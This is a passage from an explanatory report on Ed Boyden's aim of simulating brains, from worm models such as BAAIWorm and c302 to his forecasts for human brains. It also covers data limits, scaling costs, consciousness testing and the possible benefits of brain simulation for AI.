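In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks to forecast a worm's neural activity from its past activity. They pooled recordings from 284 worms, some moving, some immobilised and some asleep. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the forecasts stayed accurate for about 20 seconds, and that doubling the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. At that rate, forecasts of around two minutes would need recordings from about 8,400 worms. The test was also fairly easy, because the networks trained on the first half of each recording and predicted the second half, so they had already seen each worm. The networks received no information about what the worm sensed. The reference list of *BrainFuse* (2026), a paper on software for brain modelling, names Boyden, Simeon, Kashyap and Kording as authors of a standardised collection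 of worm activity and wiring data.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, is much closer to the molecular model that Boyden wants. It simulates 136 neurons. Each neuron is divided into compartments under 2 micrometres long and has up to 14 types of ion channel. The neurons drive a body with 96 muscles through a simplified simulation of water, and the body sends sensory signals back to the neurons. The simulated worm zigzags towards food-like chemicals, as a real worm does.

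Its parameters come from several places:

- **Measured:** the wiring, the shapes of the neurons and the anatomy of the body.
- **Checked against electrical recordings:** the models of five neurons, chosen to represent sensory, motor and other types.
- **Inferred:** the electrical properties of the other 131 neurons, which Zhao and colleagues assigned by grouping neurons with similar functions.
- **Fitted:** the properties of the synapses, which they adjusted until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings.

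The mean squared error of those correlations was 0.076, so a typical error was about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. That is a rough match, and quite different synapses could fit equally well. BAAIWorm also has only 136 neurons, half the 272 that Zanichelli and colleagues require for a "whole brain".

Later models are narrower in scope. *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025) simulates the premotor neurons, which control whether the worm crawls forwards or backwards. Its wiring comes from the connectome and its physiology from whole-brain imaging and electrical recordings. Given realistic signals from over a hundred other neurons, the model switches direction at seemingly random moments, much as real worms do. But the modellers had to supply those signals, so the model doesn't explain the activity of the rest of the brain.

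*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts the worm's changing shape from neural recordings, including recordings kept out of the training data. Each experiment captured only some of the neurons, so the researchers made the simplifying assumption that neurons are independent of one another once the behaviour is known. This works for predicting movement, but it leaves out the connections between neurons, which Boyden wants to simulate.

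### The digital sphinx

A simulated worm's convincing crawl can be weak evidence for the model behind it, as Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on the worm's connectome to a physical simulation of a fruit fly's body. The worm network received the fly's sensory signals, and a separate artificial neural network translated its motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. They trained this translator by deep reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for getting closer to a goal, here walking like a real fly.

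The model walked very realistically. Brunton and colleagues call it "biologically meaningless" because worms have no legs and their wiring did not evolve to control six. A flexible enough translator can produce good walking from activity unrelated to walking. In its assessment, the journal eLife rates the evidence for this point as solid but asks for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

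This means that a modeller who trains part of a system to produce the right movement can't then use that movement as evidence that the other parts are right. The same applies to correlations between neurons if the modeller fitted the synapses to match them. None of this proves that BAAIWorm or any other worm model is wrong.

The check that Boyden and Kording propose in The Transmitter, making the same intervention in the model and in a real worm, is harder to pass in this way. The sphinx can't be tested like this at all, because there is no animal with a worm's brain and a fly's body to compare it with.

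Randi and colleagues in effect ran the stimulation half of this check on a model built from wiring, and the model failed. Zanichelli and colleagues describe experiments on BAAIWorm in which removing synapses or the branches of neurons disrupted the simulated worm's forward movement. Those experiments show which parts the model depends on, but it would take experiments on real worms to show whether a worm depends on them in the same way.

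The same caution applies to a newer use of OpenWorm's neural model, c302. In *EurekaBench* (2026), AI agents inject current into chosen neurons and cut connections to try to discover how the model's circuit works. A successful agent learns something about c302, but someone would still have to repeat the experiment on a living worm.

None of these tests would show that a model had copied an individual worm. To test that, Kaufman suggested training two groups of worms to respond differently to the same stimulus, scanning both, and checking whether each simulated worm responds as its original did. Existing simulations would fail because their synapse strengths are fixed and don't come from any particular worm.

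### Where worm simulation stands

Boyden and Kording write that the tools for mapping and for stimulating and recording neurons are "already operating at the scale of the entire nervous system" of the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious, writing that they know of no large dataset that covers 90% of the worm's neurons and that the best coverage is roughly half. The difference is partly one of definition, since a microscope may take in the whole animal without resolving or identifying every cell. But Boyden and Kording agree that existing datasets are too small to build a whole-worm model.

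Voltage recordings are even more limited. Tokunaga and colleagues recorded several hundred worms at 20 to 250 images a second, but they recorded only individual neurons, for 30 to 60 seconds per worm. No simulation that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed includes neuropeptides, although biologists have now identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs in the worm.

Variation between worms complicates Boyden's plan to pool their data, and it may be large. Zanichelli and colleagues write that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between worms of the same age and sex. They suggest mapping 100 worms to find out how much this matters, but elsewhere in the same chapter they say more connectomes may add little because worms are so alike.

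An ordinary computer can run a simulation of the worm, so computing power is not the obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues instead blame scattered data and the lack of any laboratory with all the necessary skills. Larson has called for an institute devoted to the worm, but none existed as of September 2025.

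## What he says about human brains and when

### The forecasts

Since 2016, Boyden has given dates for the worm model he wants, but nobody has built it yet. In 2026 he also suggested a date for human brains.

| When he spoke | What he hoped for | Time given | Implied date | How he qualified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2016, Boyden on Edge | A computer model of the worm, or of a larval zebrafish's brain | Fifteen years | By 2031 | "maybe", "perhaps" |
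| April 2019, interview with Lamb | A simulated brain, "starting with a small one" | Ten years | By 2029 | A "goal" |
| February 2026, Core Memory | A model of a cell "and maybe a small brain", such as the worm's | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 | "just made up"; "ambitious but interesting to shoot for" |
| February 2026, Core Memory | Good models of mammalian brains "and maybe human brains" | Ten to fifteen years | 2036 to 2041 | "made up numbers", but "not entirely unreasonable" |

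All three dates for a small brain fall between 2029 and 2031, but only the 2016 text contains firm predictions. In it, Boyden predicted that scientists would perfect their tools for mapping, watching and controlling neural circuits, perhaps within five years and "definitely within fifteen". He also expected detailed maps of small circuits, but said only that "maybe" these would lead to a model of the worm, so the lack of one in 2031 would not prove him wrong. The prediction about tools is easier to check, and its early date, 2021, has passed. As of September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution.

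The 2019 statement is a goal, and the 2026 one is closer to a goal than a prediction. Boyden's wording is harder to prove wrong than that of Dalrymple, who put a 99.8% probability on a simulated worm by 2020 and was wrong. Boyden's date has not slipped in ten years, which counts slightly in his favour, since a forecaster who saw the work falling behind would probably have moved it. But in February 2026 he was still calling the combined experiment on a single animal his "dream experiment".

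His edited texts are much vaguer about human brains. In 2019 he told Cowen he wouldn't be surprised if "someday" scientists could make a biophysically accurate simulation. In The Transmitter in October 2025, he and Kording wrote "perhaps someday even the human brain" and warned that the journey would be long. Four months later, on Core Memory, he gave a figure of ten to fifteen years. The host had been pressing him for dates and had just asked what humans and machines would be like in thirty years. When Boyden repeated the figure a few minutes later, he applied it to understanding the human brain "deeply", which is different from modelling it. Both times, he assumed that the small models would come first. He seems to have been thinking aloud, and quoting the figure without his hedges would misrepresent him.

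Boyden may have given other dates in recordings. The published descriptions of Danaylov's 2014 interview, two Foresight Institute talks from June 2021 and April 2022, and Boyden's December 2025 talk contain no forecast.

### From 302 neurons to 100 billion

In 2016, Boyden described the route from worm to human as a series of "logarithmic jumps". The worm has 302 neurons, and the larval zebrafish has about 100,000, or about 330 times as many. A mouse has roughly 100 million, a thousand times as many as the fish, and a human has roughly 100 billion, a thousand times as many as the mouse. A human brain therefore has about 330 million times as many neurons as the worm.

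Mapping can scale to larger brains because laboratories can divide the dead tissue among themselves. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $10 billion and a human brain $10 trillion. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more complicated in shape, so the cost per neuron has to fall a long way before anyone could map a human brain.

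Researchers have densely reconstructed only small pieces of mouse and human brain. The largest mouse piece is a cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece is about the same size, or 0.00007% of a human brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at synaptic resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, at least two thousand times as much as images of a mouse brain. The best compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would still leave 16 to 22 exabytes.

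Computing power is less of an obstacle, at least for simple models. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain would take about 0.1 petaflops (a hundred trillion operations a second) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One recent graphics chip, the Blackwell Ultra, is fast enough but holds only 288 gigabytes, so the model would need four to seven chips with fast links between them. Researchers have run simulations approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters. These models use highly simplified neurons, though, and the molecular models that Boyden wants would need far more computing per neuron.

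The work on living brains is the hardest part to scale up, because nobody can divide a living brain among many microscopes. If an experimenter could stimulate one neuron a minute, day and night, and each needed only a single pulse, stimulating every neuron would take five hours in the worm and 69 days in the larval zebrafish, by which time the fish would have lost much of the transparency that makes it useful. It would take 190 years in the mouse and 190,000 years in the human.

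Stimulating several neurons at once would save time, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of neurons. In his 2024 essay, Boyden calculates that testing every sequence of five neurons in a network of 100,000 would take about 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, experiments. He suggests using a simulation to choose the few sequences worth testing. This approach could improve an existing model, but it can't provide the data needed to build the first one.

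There is also no suitable way to record neural activity in human brains. Functional MRI tracks blood flow, which changes thousands of times more slowly than neural activity, and each small block of the image contains tens to hundreds of thousands of neurons. In 2016 Boyden wanted a method that could record and control human circuits one cell and one electrical pulse at a time, but he had seen no technology that could "provably do it". Researchers have since used optogenetics in people, but only in the eye. On Core Memory he said that several dozen blind patients had received light-sensitive proteins in the retina and many researchers were waiting for the results before considering the brain.

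Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will "likely remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future". The largest recordings in mice cover about a million neurons, or 1% of the brain. They therefore recommend learning in small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its responses, then using this knowledge to fill in what nobody can record in a large brain. The compiler that Kording, Boyden and colleagues propose would do the same. If this works, simulating a human brain would require a complete molecular map but only sparse recordings.

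A compiler based on the worm may not work for human brains. In The Transmitter, Boyden and Kording point out that studies of the sea slug *Aplysia* and of crabs revealed principles that also held in mammals, such as how certain enzymes regulate the strength of synapses. But a simulator also needs numbers, and the worm's may be wrong for humans because many of its neurons signal through graded voltages, while most human neurons fire spikes. A compiler for human brains would also need data from mammalian tissue.

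Some neuroscientists are more optimistic than Boyden about how much the wiring alone can explain. Sebastian Seung summed up the idea as "I am my connectome". Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, quotes him and describes some supporting evidence, a 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain by Shiu and colleagues. They gave every neuron the same electrical properties, marked each connection as excitatory or inhibitory, and set its strength by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. This crude model still reproduced some simple behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, credit models of this kind with predicting how circuits for feeding and grooming respond, though wiring did much worse at predicting responses in the worm.

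Success with flies may not carry over to humans. Mineault notes that brain wiring varies little between flies and largely determines what they do, whereas in the mammalian cortex much depends on learning. He is also more sceptical than Boyden, judging by Boyden's dates. In September 2026, after people on social media had connected a fly connectome to video games and robots, he wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of one demonstration, in which a virtual fly plays the rhythm game Beat Saber, admitted that it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what the fly saw. Mineault says getting an intact connectome to turn sensation into movement is still a research problem. An adult fly has about 166,000 neurons in its brain and nerve cord, so this problem arises at the first of Boyden's three jumps.

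### The body and other people

On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked Boyden whether emulating a brain would require emulating the body. Boyden answered that a single thought or feeling, lasting several seconds, may take place mostly within the brain. Over longer periods other influences matter, such as molecules from gut microbes, which some researchers think can affect social behaviour. He concluded that a simulation of the brain alone might run "for a short period of time", but that moods, memory and personality might require simulating the body as well.

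Boyden also suggested that a simulation might need to account for other people. He said he is one version of himself over his morning coffee and another when he lectures or sees friends. If company brings out parts of a personality, modellers might also have to "map out the structure of human interactions".

Boyden describes a similar limit in his 2024 essay. He writes that equations for the electrical behaviour of neurons, with the right ion channels and receptors, should reproduce brain function "at least over short timescales". Over longer periods, neurons make new proteins and change their connections, so a model with fixed parts would gradually diverge from the living brain.

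Memory is a partial exception, because recalling something takes only seconds. If the map captured whatever stores old memories, a short simulation could in principle retrieve them, even if it could not form lasting new ones. But Boyden isn't sure what stores them. He told Cowen about a group in Utah that found that active neurons make virus-like particles, which can carry genetic material from one cell to another. If memories depend partly on processes like this, a map of synapses and receptors could miss some of them.

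None of this prevents a useful worm model. Haspel, Boyden and colleagues already leave learning out of their plan and connect their model to a simulated body. The same issues matter much more for uploading a person, because people hope to preserve moods, memory and personality.

### Whether a simulation would be conscious

Cowen also asked whether an uploaded Boyden would feel like him or only predict what he would do. Boyden did not choose, saying that nobody knows what consciousness is and that there is "no consciousness meter" to detect it. He thought a conversation would not be enough to settle it, now that people talk to Siri and Alexa, and that one would need to know something about the machine's internal state. Mineault says flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

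By 2026 Boyden had an idea for investigating the question, and he explained his idea on Core Memory. Neuroscientists mostly study behaviour, he said, but a person can daydream all morning without acting on it or mentioning it. In a simulated brain, researchers could look for patterns of activity that have no link to behaviour and work out what information those patterns process. This might lead to a theory of subjective experience. To test the theory, researchers would use electric fields or another method to produce the same pattern in the brains of consenting volunteers, and ask the volunteers whether their experience changed.

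If the volunteers reported a particular feeling when they received the pattern, but not when they received a sham treatment or a different pattern, that would be good evidence that the pattern helps cause that feeling in people. It would be more informative than a brain scan, which can show only that the pattern and the feeling occur together.

The test could not show that the simulation feels anything, because the volunteers are already conscious. It could show what changes their experience, but not whether the same pattern in a computer would produce any experience. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on the pattern alone would take a positive result as support for a conscious simulation, while someone who thinks it depends on living tissue could accept the result without drawing that conclusion.

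The test also relies on behaviour, because the volunteers have to say what they felt. If a pattern of brain activity has no link to behaviour, that is only weak evidence that it is linked to experience, since Boyden himself stresses that most of what the brain does is unconscious. A negative result would be hard to interpret, because electric fields applied from outside the head affect large groups of cells and might fail to reproduce a pattern that depends on particular neurons. Researchers would also need to know what the human version of the pattern looks like, and they are unlikely to learn that from a model of a worm.

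### What brain simulation might do for AI

Boyden has two main reasons for thinking that simulated brains could help artificial intelligence. One is ethics. He told Lamb in 2019 that AI was not known for ethical judgements, and that simulating the brain's computations might lead to "an AI with ethical values". On Core Memory he linked this to the fear of creating something people can't control. If scientists knew what the brain does when someone makes an ethical or empathetic judgement, they might be able to reproduce it in a machine.

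This would require a model of a human brain, or at least of a mammal's, so it could not come soon. Copying the mechanism would not guarantee good judgement either, because human brains also produce cruelty. Engineers would still have to decide which judgements to copy.

His other reason is that brains might suggest new designs for AI. He said in 2026 that he had not seen anyone propose a radically different architecture, and wondered whether "a little bit of brain data could go a long way". Engineers could take a simple circuit pattern from a brain and scale it up, as they have done with today's networks. A worm model might be enough to start this work, and in The Transmitter he and Kording list new AI designs among the possible benefits of such a model.

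In the same Core Memory interview, published on 19 February 2026, Boyden doubted that AI could match human creativity. He said humans "still have vastly the upper hand" in generating entirely new ideas for many real-world problems, though perhaps not for contrived or competition problems. He asked whether a language model had built anything as important as PCR, the method for copying DNA, or the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but acknowledged that he might be setting too high a standard. He also said AI was not his core expertise.

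AI systems made major mathematical discoveries later in 2026, which weakens any general doubt that they can produce important new ideas. But a computer can check a proof, whereas inventions like PCR and CRISPR have to work in a laboratory.
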